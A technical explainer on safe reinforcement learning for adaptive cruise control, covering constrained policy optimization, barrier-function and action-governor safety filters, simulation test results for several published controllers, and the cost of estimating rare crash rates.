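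The behavior such a limit permits depends on how much each event adds to the cost. If a low-TTC step added 0.1 and a crash added 100, then, ignoring discounting, one crash per hundred episodes would add as much to the average cost per episode as ten low-TTC steps in every episode. Because TTC depends on closing speed, a policy could also tailgate indefinitely at the speed of the car ahead and stay within the limit.

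### The Lagrangian method

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to keep the penalty but adjust it during training. The training algorithm maximizes

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the current price of cost. Training alternates between two updates. The first changes the policy's weights to increase this expression with λ fixed. The second measures the policy's cost and changes the multiplier:

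new λ = max(0, λ + α × (measured cost − d))

The step size α controls how fast the crash penalty λ changes. With a limit of 0.01 and α = 1,000, a policy that crashes in 5% of episodes raises λ from 0 to 40 points per crash. If the crash rate then falls to 3%, 1.2% and 0.4% over the next three updates, λ rises to 60, rises to 62 and drops to 56. Setting α to zero keeps λ constant, which is the ordinary fixed penalty.

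In this example λ keeps rising after the collision rate starts to fall, because it sums past violations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, describe it as a pure integral controller, which reacts only to accumulated error. Such a controller responds late, overshoots and oscillates, so the policy is unsafe while λ is small and too cautious once λ has grown large. A common fix adds terms for the current violation and its rate of change, though Zhang and colleagues warn that these need careful tuning for each task. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, instead add a correction that applies only while the policy exceeds the limit and is stronger where the cost responds weakly to changes in the weights.

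Noise makes this problem worse when crashes are rare. If a policy crashes in 1% of episodes and each batch has 100 episodes, 37% of batches contain no crash, and λ falls after each of them. Zhao and colleagues collect 2,048 steps per policy update, which is about three and a half minutes of driving. A policy that crashed once an hour would have no collisions in most batches. This is a good practical reason to include near-misses in the cost, despite the blind spot.

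The method also requires an achievable limit, and Belouadah and colleagues assume that at least one policy meets it with room to spare. That assumption fails for the starting ranges of Dagdanov and colleagues if the collision-rate limit is 0.01, because a collision is unavoidable from about 5.6% of starts when braking is limited to 4 m/s². The multiplier would then keep rising until comfort and speed had little weight in the objective, and the collision rate would still be above the limit.

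### Projection-based constrained policy optimization

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) uses a two-step update instead of a multiplier that adapts over many rounds. The reward step improves the reward while ignoring the cost limit, but it stays within a trust region, a small neighbourhood of the current policy whose size, δ, limits how much the action probabilities can change. If the resulting policy breaks the cost limit, the projection step moves it to the nearest policy that satisfies the limit.

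For a neural network the algorithm approximates the cost by a straight line around the current weights. Let s be the change in weights from the reward step, q the gradient of the cost (how fast it rises with each weight), and e the current cost minus the limit. In the simplest version, which measures distance directly between weights, the update is

new weights = old weights + s − max(0, (q·s + e) / |q|²) × q

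For example, a policy with only two weights might have a cost of 0.008 and a limit of 0.01, so e = −0.002. The reward step is s = (0.1, 0) and the cost gradient is q = (0.05, 0.05). The reward step alone would raise the predicted cost by 0.005, to 0.013. The projection subtracts 0.6 × q, which is (0.03, 0.03), and leaves a total change of (0.07, −0.03). The first weight keeps most of its increase, and the decrease in the second weight helps bring the predicted cost down to the limit of 0.01.

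The true cost can still exceed the limit, because the straight line is only an approximation. Yang and colleagues prove a bound for a version that measures distance between action probabilities. If the old policy satisfied the limit, the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from taking one action from the new policy instead of the old. With the settings that Zhao and colleagues list, δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 443ε. Even if ε were only 0.01, the bound would be 5.4, against a limit of 1. Actual overshoots are probably far smaller, but the theorem does not rule out a large one. The bound is looser still if the old policy was already over the limit.

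A policy can also be so far over the limit that no policy in the trust region satisfies it. In that case, Zhao and colleagues' algorithm ignores the reward and takes a step to lower the cost. If the whole trust region is safe, the algorithm takes an ordinary reward step. It uses projection only when some, but not all, of the policies in the trust region satisfy the limit.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that Lagrangian and projection methods generally do not guarantee that the policy stays within its limit throughout training. For their own method, they prove that the violation stays, with high probability, below a margin that depends on bias in the estimates and on the number of episodes simulated per update. For a constraint on the probability of a collision, one of their two conditions requires about 350,000 episodes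 per update to limit sampling error to half a percentage point at 95% confidence. At a collision rate near 1%, an ordinary estimate needs about 1,500 episodes for the same precision. The theorem requires more because it assumes nothing about the true rate.

### What an expected-cost limit permits

Suppose training succeeds and the policy's collision rate is exactly 0.01. The limit applies to an average, so the policy could have a 1% chance of crashing in every scenario, or it could crash every time in 1% of scenarios and never in the rest. If sharp cut-ins make up 1% of the training scenarios, a policy could hit every car that cuts in sharply and still meet the limit, as long as it never crashes in the other scenarios.

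Discounting weakens the limit further. At a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a collision 200 steps ahead has a weight of 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. With steps of a tenth of a second, that collision is only 20 seconds away. The weight falls below 0.01 after 90 steps, so a policy that crashes in every episode, but never in the first nine seconds, satisfies a discounted limit of 0.01. At a factor of 0.99, a policy that crashes in every episode still satisfies that limit if it never crashes in the first 46 seconds.

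*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses separate discount factors for the safety cost and the reward. Because simulated drives have a fixed maximum length, an engineer can leave the cost undiscounted and still discount the reward.

The survey compares seven forms of constraint. Some limit an average, some limit the probability of any safety violation during an episode, and the strictest must hold at every step with probability 1. The table applies four versions to two bad policies, with a collision cost of 1 and a limit of 0.01 in the first three rows.

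| Constraint | Always crashes in 1% of scenarios | Crashes in every episode, after 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, discounted at 0.95 | allowed | allowed |
| Expected cost, undiscounted | allowed | not allowed |
| Probability of a crash in an episode | allowed | not allowed |
| No unsafe state at any step | not allowed | not allowed |

The second and third rows agree for crashes because an episode ends at its first crash, so the average number of crashes per episode equals the probability of one. The rows differ for costs that can recur within an episode. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of entering an unsafe state is never more than the expected number of unsafe steps. Limiting the expected number of steps with a short gap to 0.01 therefore keeps the probability of any short gap at or below 1%. This limit is stricter than necessary, since an episode with 50 such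 steps counts 50 times.

### A barrier condition for the gap

A constraint that must hold at every step calls for a safety filter, which checks every action. Many filters use a control barrier function, a margin that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter limits how quickly the margin may shrink, so that the margin never falls below zero.

For ACC a natural margin is

h = g − g₀ − Tv

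where g is the gap, g₀ a minimum gap, T a time headway and v the ego vehicle's speed. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* uses this margin with T = 1.8 s and no minimum gap. If the filter acts once every Δ seconds, it can require

next h ≥ (1 − η) × h

with η between 0 and 1. At η = 0.1 the margin may lose at most a tenth of its value per step. After k steps it is at least (1 − η)ᵏ times its starting value, so a margin that starts at or above zero stays there.

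To turn this into a rule for the throttle and brakes, let u be the lead vehicle's speed, aₗ its acceleration and a the ego vehicle's acceleration, both constant during the step. The gap changes by (u − v)Δ + ½(aₗ − a)Δ², and the ego vehicle's speed changes by aΔ. Substituting both into the condition and solving for a gives

a ≤ [ηh + (u − v)Δ + ½aₗΔ²] / (TΔ + ½Δ²)

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s, 42 m behind a leader at a steady 20 m/s. With g₀ = 5 m and T = 1.4 s, the margin is 42 − 5 − 35 = 2 m. With Δ = 0.1 s and η = 0.1, the numerator is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and the denominator is 0.145, so a can be at most −2.1 m/s². If the policy proposes accelerating at 0.5 m/s², the filter brakes at 2.1 m/s² instead, and the margin after the step is 1.8 m, nine-tenths of its previous value. If the policy proposes braking at 3 m/s², the filter does not change the action.

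*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) finds the acceptable action by solving a small optimization problem at every step. Headway is a hard constraint, and reaching the driver's chosen speed is a soft goal that is relaxed when the two conflict. For a filter that makes the smallest possible change to a policy's proposed acceleration, the solution is the lower of that acceleration and the bound above.

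### When no action satisfies the condition

The derivation assumes that the car can brake as hard as the formula requires. At the boundary, where h = 0, a car closing at w m/s on a leader moving at constant speed must brake at w/1.45 m/s² with these settings. A braking limit of 4 m/s² is therefore enough only for closing speeds up to 5.8 m/s. A car at 30 m/s that comes up behind a leader at 10 m/s with a gap of 47 m has exactly the required headway, but would need to brake at nearly 14 m/s². With a limit of 4 m/s² it cannot avoid a crash, because it would need a gap of more than 50 m to slow down in time.

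The filter therefore has to protect a smaller set of states, from which the car can keep its headway using the brakes it has. For a leader at constant speed and a braking limit B, working out where the margin is lowest during full braking gives the condition

h ≥ (w − TB)² / (2B) whenever w > TB

In the example this adds 26 m, so the ego vehicle must start braking at a gap of 73 m. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* derives two such sets that also allow for changes in the leader's speed. One is conservative but has a simple formula, and the other is the largest possible set if rolling resistance is ignored.

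Hailemichael, Ayalew and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Filtering for Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Cruise Control*, design a filter for trucks. Its margin is the gap minus a minimum gap, with no term for speed, so an action changes the margin very slowly. Braking 1 m/s² harder for a tenth of a second changes the gap by only 5 mm. Their condition therefore also uses the rate at which the gap is changing, with one gain for each quantity. To choose the gains, they simulate a worst case in which a fully loaded truck is travelling downhill at top speed when the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. They adjust the gains and repeat the simulation until the margin stays positive throughout.

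A filter that looks only one step ahead can approve an action that makes a crash certain. MathWorks' *Train RL Agent for Adaptive Cruise Control with Constraint Enforcement* fits a linear model to 1,000 recorded steps and uses it to keep the gap at the next step at 5 m or more. The model's typical error is less than a millimetre. But if the ego vehicle is closing at 20 m/s from 8 m away, the gap at the next step will be about 6 m even if it accelerates, so the filter approves the acceleration. By then the car would need 20 m to shed its closing speed, even braking at 10 m/s². The example also requires the ego vehicle to drive at 10 m/s or more, so it cannot maintain a minimum gap if the lead vehicle stops.

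### The robust action governor

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) compute the safe states directly instead of choosing a margin by hand. Their ACC model uses a time step of 0.5 s. The ego vehicle can accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s², and the lead vehicle at up to 1.5 m/s². A state is acceptable if the headway is between 1 and 2 seconds or, at speeds below 5 m/s, if the gap is within a fixed range.

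The calculation starts with the set of unacceptable states and works backwards. It first adds every state from which, whatever the ego vehicle does, the lead vehicle, acting within its limits, can cause an unacceptable state one step later. It then repeats this step with the enlarged set, and so on. The final set contains the unrecoverable states, and all other states form the safe set. From every state in the safe set, the ego vehicle has at least one action that keeps it there for every permitted acceleration of the lead vehicle.

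The governor uses this set to filter actions, making the smallest change to each proposed action that keeps the next state in the safe set, whatever the lead vehicle does within its limits. This is a stronger check than looking one step ahead, because the safe set accounts for everything that can happen later. It is also less cautious than many hand-designed margins, since it excludes only states from which no controller could guarantee an acceptable headway.

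The exact guarantee requires either infinitely many rounds or a set that has stopped growing, but Li and colleagues stop after ten rounds, which cover five seconds of driving. A state from which trouble becomes certain only in the sixth second would therefore still count as safe. Ten rounds may well be enough at city speeds, but at motorway speeds a car braking at 3 m/s² can need more than five seconds to slow to the speed of the car ahead.

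### Assumptions behind a filter

A barrier condition or a governor gives a mathematical guarantee about a model of the road. That guarantee applies to a real car only if several assumptions hold.

- The vehicle model must be accurate, or the filter must allow for its errors. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) analyses a margin with a headway of 1.8 s on a road of uncertain slope. An unexpected 5% downhill slope can push that margin up to 0.9 m below zero, if the filter lets the margin shrink at about the rate in the earlier example.
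- The brakes must deliver what the filter assumes. If a wet road halves the available braking, the car needs twice the distance to match its leader's speed.
- The lead vehicle must stay within its assumed limits. Li and colleagues took theirs from a standard test cycle for city driving, which contains no emergency stops. Suppose both cars drive at 15 m/s with a gap of 15 m, which their filter accepts. If the leader then brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops, an ego vehicle limited to 3 m/s² hits it.
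- The sensors must be right and prompt. In the worked example, a radar that overestimates the gap by 2 m leads the filter to brake at 2.1 m/s² when the true gap calls for 3.4 m/s². A delay of 0.3 s at the same closing speed uses up another 1.5 m.
- The car must start in the safe set, where a suitable action exists. If another car cuts in 25 m ahead while both drive at 25 m/s, the margin drops at once to −15 m, and the barrier condition demands braking at about 10 m/s². The filter then needs a fallback, such as full braking, and the guarantee is gone until the car has recovered.

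Sudden cut-ins and emergency stops are also when a driver most needs the filter. An engineer can assume that the car ahead brakes harder and the controlled car brakes less strongly, but this shrinks the safe set, so the controlled car has to keep larger gaps in ordinary traffic.

### What carries over to a retrained policy

Li and colleagues make no assumptions about the controller behind their filter. If engineers retrain a policy on newly found failures and keep the same filter, the old proof still applies as long as the car, the sensors and the traffic still match its assumptions. If they refit the filter's own model to new data, as the MathWorks method allows, they must check the new filter again. They should also check comfort, because if a policy keeps proposing too much throttle, the filter determines most of the car's commands.

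The guarantee covers the policy and the filter together. Hailemichael and colleagues expect a policy trained behind a filter to learn where the boundaries are and stop proposing unsafe actions. Whether it does probably depends on which action the training credits with the reward. Li and colleagues record the policy's original proposal with the reward that the corrected action earned, so an unsafe proposal earns the same reward as the safe action that replaced it. A policy trained this way has little reason to avoid unsafe proposals, and retraining could make it more dangerous without the filter even if tests with the filter on show no extra violations.

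When training produces a policy that meets the limit, that result applies only to the policy's current weights. Each update produces a new policy, and even the projection method's bound allows that policy to exceed the limit. Engineers therefore have to measure the collision rate again after every update, on new scenarios. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence takes at least 300 episodes without a collision. The chance of failure can also add up over repeated updates. Mestres and colleagues prove that their safety bound holds over K updates with probability at least 1 − K × p, where p is the allowed chance of failure at each update. If p is 5%, the guaranteed probability falls to zero after 20 updates.

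A limit on expected cost does not prevent regressions, even when it is perfectly enforced. If retraining fixes the crashes in 1% of scenarios but causes crashes in a different 1%, the expected cost stays at 0.01 and the constraint holds both before and after retraining.

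## Simulation tests of controllers trained or filtered for safety

Simulation tests usually run a controller with fixed weights through a set of scenarios and compare it with another controller. For ACC the results look good, and several groups report no collisions. These results mean less when the scenarios are easy or the other controller is easy to beat, and both were true of some early tests.

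### Early tests of filters and constraints

In 2021 Li and colleagues tested their action governor, the filter that keeps the car within a precomputed set of safe states, in a two-car simulation. The lead car drove random 30-second pieces of a standard city-driving cycle. The researchers started with a controller that kept a 2.5 s headway and trained it to keep 1.5 s, within limits of 1 and 2 s. Because the controller started outside those limits, ordinary reinforcement learning violated them often at first, and still did occasionally after training. With the governor there were no violations during or after training. The training curves are averages over 20 repeated experiments. Choosing each action took about 30 ms, well within the half-second time step.

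Two features of this test favoured the governor. The lead vehicle drove the same cycle that had supplied the governor's acceleration limits, so it never exceeded them. The ordinary learner's reward fell gradually as it strayed from 1.5 s, with no separate penalty for leaving the permitted range. The test confirms that the governor works when its assumptions hold, but comparing it with a learner that had a proper safety penalty would have been a harder test.

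Hailemichael and colleagues included such an opponent in 2023. They simulated a truck weighing 5 to 10 tons, with ten gears, behind a vehicle that followed standard driving cycles. One controller learned behind their barrier filter. Another learned without a filter but lost 1 point for coming too close and 10 for a crash. A conventional feedback controller served as the baseline. During training the filtered truck never crashed or came closer than the minimum gap, while the penalised learner had to make unsafe moves before it learned to avoid them. They then tested all three on different driving cycles with a 9-ton truck:

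| | Conventional | Learned with filter | Learned with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway fuel economy | 8.6 mpg | 9.3 mpg | 9.31 mpg |
| Highway average gap | 95 m | 74 m | 73 m |
| Urban fuel economy | 6.8 mpg | 7.35 mpg | 7.38 mpg |
| Urban average gap | 42 m | 39 m | 38 m |

The filtered controller used less fuel than the conventional one, with gains of 8.3% on the highway and 7.9% in town, partly because it chose higher gears. But the two learned controllers were almost identical, so the filter's main benefit in this experiment was safe training. That would matter much more for a truck that keeps learning on the road than for one that learns in a simulator.

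Constrained training does not prevent safety violations while the controller is learning. Zhao and colleagues published SFRL-ACC, a controller trained with the projection method, in the journal *Sensors* in 2024. They trained it on an urban highway in the CARLA 0.9.12 driving simulator, with a target speed of 16 m/s. Between updates 100 and 500, the safety cost fluctuated around 400, against a limit of 1. It fell below the limit only after about 1,200 of the 2,000 updates, which is roughly 68 hours of simulated driving.

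After training, Zhao and colleagues ran six sets of ten trials in each of three situations: following at constant speed, a braking lead vehicle and a cut-in. The baseline was model predictive control, which uses a model of the car to plan several steps ahead before every action. SFRL-ACC had no collisions, and its TTC never fell below the threshold of 4 s. The baseline's TTC fell below it a few times when the lead vehicle braked, and more often in cut-ins. SFRL-ACC began to slow within 0.3 s of the lead vehicle braking, whereas in the cut-in test the baseline reacted dozens of time steps later, a delay of seconds.

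Zhao and colleagues blame the baseline's slow calculations for that delay. A planner that reacts seconds late is a weak opponent, though, and tuning may explain part of the gap. A journal referee for Zhao and colleagues asked them to explain how they had tuned it, and wrote that they had neither analysed nor demonstrated their own controller's stability and robustness. (The referee accepted the revised paper.)

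Zero collisions in 180 trials is also limited evidence of a low collision rate. Zhao and colleagues criticise an earlier learned controller, SAINT-ACC, for a collision rate of 1%, but a controller with that rate would have a 16% chance of completing 180 trials without a collision. For any one of the three situations, 60 trials without a collision only show that the rate is probably below 5%.

Selvaraj, Vitale and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Autopilot*, tested the Lagrangian method on recorded traffic. They trained three controllers to imitate aggressive, normal and conservative drivers, each with a constraint to keep a headway of at least 1 s. The lead vehicle repeated real drives from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The constraint made much difference only for the aggressive controller, since the other two styles keep larger headways anyway. The aggressive controller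 kept its headway close to 1 s and braked gently whenever it fell below that, while a version trained without the constraint moved to unsafe headways.

One would hope to see this from a constraint, but Selvaraj and colleagues show only one test drive per style and give no collision rate. The drives are also short. Each recording covers 420 m of road, which takes 14 seconds at 30 m/s.

### Braking with another car behind

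Chen, Gong and Yang (2025), in *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases*, simulated three vehicles with the learned controller in the middle one, adding the car behind that two-car simulations leave out. The controller receives the gap, speed and acceleration for the cars ahead and behind. Its reward falls as either gap shrinks, with a 3,000-point penalty for a collision. The test counts any gap below 2 m, ahead or behind, as a collision, so the count includes some very near misses.

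Chen and colleagues varied how hard the front and rear vehicles braked, using 20 values for each between 0 and 7.5 m/s², and ran each of the 400 combinations 100 times. They excluded combinations from the success rate if the middle car would run out of room whatever it did. To identify these combinations, they had the front and rear vehicles start braking at the same moment, as if the middle car were not there, and checked whether the gap between them always stayed large enough for it.

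For example, suppose all three vehicles are 4.5 m long and travel at 25 m/s, with their centres 18 m apart, as in the training scenarios. If the rear vehicle brakes at least as hard as the front one, there is always enough room. If the front vehicle brakes at 7.5 m/s², the rear one must brake at 4.8 m/s² or more to leave space for the middle car and 2 m on each side of it. The success rate excludes runs in which the rear vehicle brakes too gently to leave that space.

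Among the combinations that left room, the learned controller avoided a collision in 99% of runs and the baseline in 36.77%. The baseline brakes at 7.5 m/s², but only once the TTC to the front vehicle falls below 1.4 s. The TTC starts out infinite because all vehicles start at the same speed. In the example above, if the front vehicle brakes at 7.5 m/s², nearly a second passes before the baseline reacts. At 25 m/s, that delay adds 24 m to the car's stopping distance, and the gap was only 13.5 m.

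The 36.77% is the score of a bare emergency-braking rule, not the failure rate of cars on sale. An ordinary ACC system also responds to a shrinking gap, so it would probably start slowing earlier. The 99% is more informative because the test excludes situations that no controller could have handled.

The learned controller sometimes did the opposite of what a driver would expect. For example, when a truck cut in behind the car just as the vehicle ahead began to brake, the controller accelerated to make room and then braked harder. A filter that checks only the gap ahead might have blocked that acceleration.

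### A safety margin from prediction errors

The most detailed of these tests adds filters to policies that no longer learn. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a filter could keep such policies safe when the car is heavier, the road steeper or the brakes weaker than in training. Their filter uses the headway margin from barrier function theory, which is the gap minus 3 m and minus the distance the ego vehicle travels in 1.5 seconds at its current speed. This margin must not fall below zero, so at 15 m/s the car has to keep a gap of at least 25.5 m.

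The filter predicts this margin one step (0.1 seconds) ahead. To measure the prediction errors, Zhou and colleagues recorded 500 steps in normal conditions and compared each with the prediction of a simple model, which assumes, for example, that the lead vehicle keeps its speed. They combined the errors in speed, gap and slope into one number per step and took the 451st smallest of the 500, which was 0.092.

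This technique is called conformal prediction. If the next step comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its prediction error is at most 0.092 m with at least 90% probability, whatever the shape of the distribution. The filter therefore requires a predicted headway margin of at least that much instead of zero.

The filter checks this with eight models of the car, which combine two masses (1,500 and 1,800 kg), two slopes (flat and 3°) and two levels of engine and brake response (full and 70%). It then picks the action closest to the policy's that passes the check in every model. Braking harder always improves the predicted headway, so the filter reduces the proposed force just enough to pass the check in the strictest model. If even full braking fails the check, or the calculation fails, the filter applies full braking.

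Zhou and colleagues compared several versions of this idea:

- The static filter always uses the 9 cm margin and all eight models.
- The adaptive filter reconsiders every ten steps. It raises the margin if the errors over the last 100 steps have been larger, and it drops models that fit recent driving poorly.
- The envelope filter uses a fixed margin of 45 cm.
- The robust barrier filter adds no margin but lets the headway margin shrink by at most 20% per step in all eight models.
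- The nominal barrier filter applies the same 20% rule with one model only.

Each filter was tested with the same 12 controllers: eight trained by reinforcement learning from recorded data, three trained to imitate recorded driving, and the hand-written IDM. The controlled car had four conditions: normal, heavier, on a slope, and heavier on a slope with weaker brakes. The lead vehicle slowed from 15 to 7 m/s in one scenario and from 10 m/s to a standstill in the other. In both, it braked at 4 m/s² and then sped up again. With 25 random starts for each combination of controller, condition and scenario, every method was tested on the same 2,400 episodes of up to 50 seconds.

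### Headway violations and crashes

| Method | Safe episodes of 2,400 | Collisions | Steps on which the filter changed the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,001 | 904 | none |
| Nominal barrier filter | 1,785 | 0 | 8.1% |
| Static filter | 2,133 | 0 | 6.5% |
| Adaptive filter | 2,262 | 0 | 6.6% |
| Envelope filter | 2,287 | 0 | 6.8% |
| Robust barrier filter | 2,375 | 0 | 8.0% |

The controllers crashed in more than a third of the episodes without a filter and in none with any of the filters. The nominal barrier filter still had 615 unsafe episodes, because an episode counts as safe only if the headway margin stays at or above zero at every step.

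A car at 15 m/s with a gap of 25 m breaks the headway rule by half a metre, whereas a collision means a gap of 0.5 m or less. The violations were also mostly brief. In a smaller test by Zhou and colleagues with the 45 cm margin, 11 of 120 episodes were unsafe. They contained 119 violating steps in total, which averaged at most about a second per unsafe episode. Even the IDM, without a filter, kept the required headway throughout in only 93 of its 200 episodes.

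A headway violation shows that the car has used up the reserve it was supposed to keep for an emergency, so a filter that allows fewer violations leaves more room for unexpected events. But the difference between 1,785 and 2,375 safe episodes only reflects how well the car kept its distance, and this test cannot rank the filters on crashes.

The absence of crashes in 2,400 episodes does not show that the controllers' crash rate is zero. If all the episodes were independent, the 95% upper limit on that rate would be about 0.13%. But the episodes reuse the same 200 starts with 12 controllers, and if all 12 always had the same result from a given start, the limit would be 1.5%. The correct limit is somewhere between these values and applies only to the two scenarios tested.

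### Fixed and adaptive margins

Adding a margin helps. In a separate comparison of 2,400 paired episodes, Zhou and colleagues ran the eight-model filter with and without the 9 cm margin. The margin raised the number of safe episodes from 1,993 to 2,102, making 110 unsafe episodes safe and one safe episode unsafe.

Adjusting the margin while driving is harder to justify. The adaptive filter beat the static one, but so did the envelope filter, which keeps a fixed 45 cm margin and was safe in slightly more episodes than the adaptive filter. In another test, Zhou and colleagues used one set of drives to choose a fixed margin from eight candidates, then tested it on 180 new drives. The fixed margin was safe in 162 of them and the adaptive filter in 158. This difference is too small to show that either is better, or that the two are equal. Dropping poorly fitting models made no difference to safety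 when Zhou and colleagues tested that change alone.

Adaptation could improve little here, probably because the largest errors all had the same cause. When the lead vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², it loses 0.4 m/s in one step, so a model that assumes constant speed is wrong by exactly that amount. Over 97% of the errors above the 9 cm threshold came while the lead vehicle was changing speed. A fixed margin of 45 cm is larger than this error from the start. The test of adaptation would have been fairer if the lead vehicle had braked at a different, unknown rate in each episode.

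The same calculation shows that the margin protects rather indirectly. Almost all of the error is in the lead vehicle's speed, which does not appear in the headway margin, and the predicted gap is off by only 2 cm. The margin's extra centimetres mainly make the filter intervene a little earlier.

The 90% guarantee also applies only to individual steps, and each episode has 500. In one set of 120 episodes, 97% of separately sampled steps had errors below the threshold, but every full episode had at least one step where the error reached or exceeded it. Zhou and colleagues state that their guarantee does not extend to whole drives.

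The robust barrier filter probably did best because it starts braking much sooner. If the ego vehicle is closing at 5 m/s, the 20% rule requires braking once the headway margin falls below 2.5 m, while the static filter waits until about 0.6 m. Once the margin is gone, holding the headway takes about 3.2 m/s² of braking, and the heavier car can brake at only 3.3 m/s². The robust filter also changes more actions than the adaptive one but causes less jerk, which fits this explanation.

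The adaptive filter's remaining advantage is speed. It took 2.4 ms per step on a data-centre graphics card, against 3.1 ms for the robust filter. Both times are small fractions of a 100 ms step, so the difference would matter only on much slower hardware.

Some of the emergency braking was also unnecessary. In a test with 90,000 steps, the adaptive filter fell back on full braking 1,241 times. In 808 of these cases no action passed the check, but in the other 433 the solver failed to find an acceptable action that existed. Because the action is a single number, a simpler method could find the strictest limit directly.

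### Filtering as an alternative to retraining

A filter does not change the policy's weights, so it cannot make the policy forget anything. Zhou and colleagues also checked for regressions by comparing each episode with and without the filter. The adaptive filter made 1,261 of the 1,399 unsafe episodes safe, and none of the 1,001 safe episodes became unsafe.

No retraining method can guarantee that. But the result is less surprising than it looks, because the filter can only reduce the car's acceleration, and braking harder rarely does harm in a simulation with no car behind. In Chen and colleagues' three-vehicle test, unnecessary braking could cause a collision.

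Filtering also has practical advantages. If a car has to carry heavier loads, engineers can add a model of the heavier car to the filter instead of collecting new data and retraining. They can also put the same filter around any policy, as the 12 controllers show.

The adaptive filter makes the ride rougher and does not improve the policy itself. Typical peak jerk rose from 0.9 m/s³ without a filter to 3.2 m/s³ with the adaptive one, although crashes cut many of the unfiltered drives short. If the filter fails or an engineer removes it, the car is left with the same policy, which crashed in 904 of 2,400 episodes without a filter.

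Engineers can also combine safety training with filtering. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), which concerns cooperating vehicles rather than ACC, describes training existing policies further with a filter in place and a penalty each time the filter intervenes. With the best filter, all 20 training runs were free of collisions once training was under way. The filter went from changing 13.7% of actions to changing 6.1%, and the policy also became safe without the filter. Traffic flow rose from 0.86 to 1.02 vehicles per second, so the policy did not become safe by keeping vehicles stationary.

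The penalty probably made the difference, because it discourages unsafe proposals and Li and colleagues' training does not. But further training also makes regressions possible again.

### Lead vehicles, sensors and scenarios outside the tests

In Zhou and colleagues' two scenarios, the lead vehicle never brakes harder than 4 m/s², and no episode starts much above 15 m/s. At 30 m/s, their headway rule allows a gap of 48 m. If the lead vehicle then braked to a stop at 8 m/s², a following car that can brake at only 4 m/s² would hit it at about 8 m/s, even if it braked fully at once. The filter could prevent every collision in the tests and still allow this one.

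One response is to learn the lead vehicle's behaviour from data instead of assuming a limit. Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, collect samples of the lead vehicle's acceleration and design the filter for all but the most extreme of them. On average their filter allows the car 5.9 m/s² more acceleration than one built for the worst case. In 10,000 simulated trials, 99.97% met the safety criterion, against a target of 85%. (A trial passes if a large enough share of its short time windows stays safe, so this is not the share of drives without a violation.)

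The guarantee assumes that the lead vehicle's acceleration at each step is independent of the step before, which is doubtful. If a driver brakes at 4 m/s² in 5% of all steps and the steps are independent, 20 such steps in a row would practically never happen. Real drivers brake this way whenever they slow down substantially, and so does the lead vehicle in Zhou and colleagues' braking scenario. Testing a filter on independent accelerations therefore barely covers sustained braking, the situation the filter is meant to handle.

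These tests mostly leave out sensor error. Zhou and colleagues give their filter the exact state from the simulator. A radar that overestimates the gap by half a metre would erase even the 45 cm margin. Hailemichael and colleagues left measurement noise to future work. Chen and colleagues trained a network to correct the positions estimated from a car's camera and report that the cars then stopped without colliding in CARLA, but they do not say how many runs they tried.

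The choice of scenarios and the length of the test can each decide the result. Zhou and colleagues' main comparison includes no cut-ins and no downhill driving, where braking is weakest. Its slope seems to be uphill, since the controllers kept their distance better on it than on the flat. In one group of 120 episodes, the adaptive filter was safe in all of them after 10 seconds and in 87.5% after 50 seconds. In the braking scenario, the lead vehicle first brakes at 10 seconds, so the shorter test would have ended just before the dangerous part began.

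## Estimating rare failures by directed search

If a controller crashes in one episode in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random episodes has a 90% chance of recording no collisions. Directed search uses the results of earlier simulated drives to choose later ones, so that more of them come close to a crash. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A method that is good at finding any failure may be useless for estimating the probability of failure.

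### The cost of random sampling

The standard error of a failure probability p estimated from n random episodes is √(p(1 − p)/n). For small p, the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. A relative standard error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, however rare they are.

| Failure probability | Episodes needed for a 10% standard error | Simulated driving, at 25 s per episode |
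|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 9.5 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 79 years |

In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016) needed 430 million ordinary simulations to estimate a crash rate to within 20% at 80% confidence. That precision requires observing about 40 crashes, so their simulated car crashed roughly once in 10 million runs.

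### Five search methods

Dagdanov and colleagues tried four search methods on learned ACC policies, with random sampling for comparison. Each scenario consists of four numbers: the ego vehicle's starting speed, the starting gap, and the lead vehicle's starting and target speeds. Each method had 8,192 simulated drives to find scenarios with a low time-to-collision (TTC).

Grid search divides each range into evenly spaced values and simulates every combination. With four numbers, 8,192 drives allow only nine values per number, so the tested gaps between 10 and 120 m would be about 14 m apart. Adding a fifth number at the same spacing would require 59,049 drives. The share of grid points that fail gives a rough failure probability if all scenarios are equally likely. Otherwise the researcher has to weight each point by its probability.

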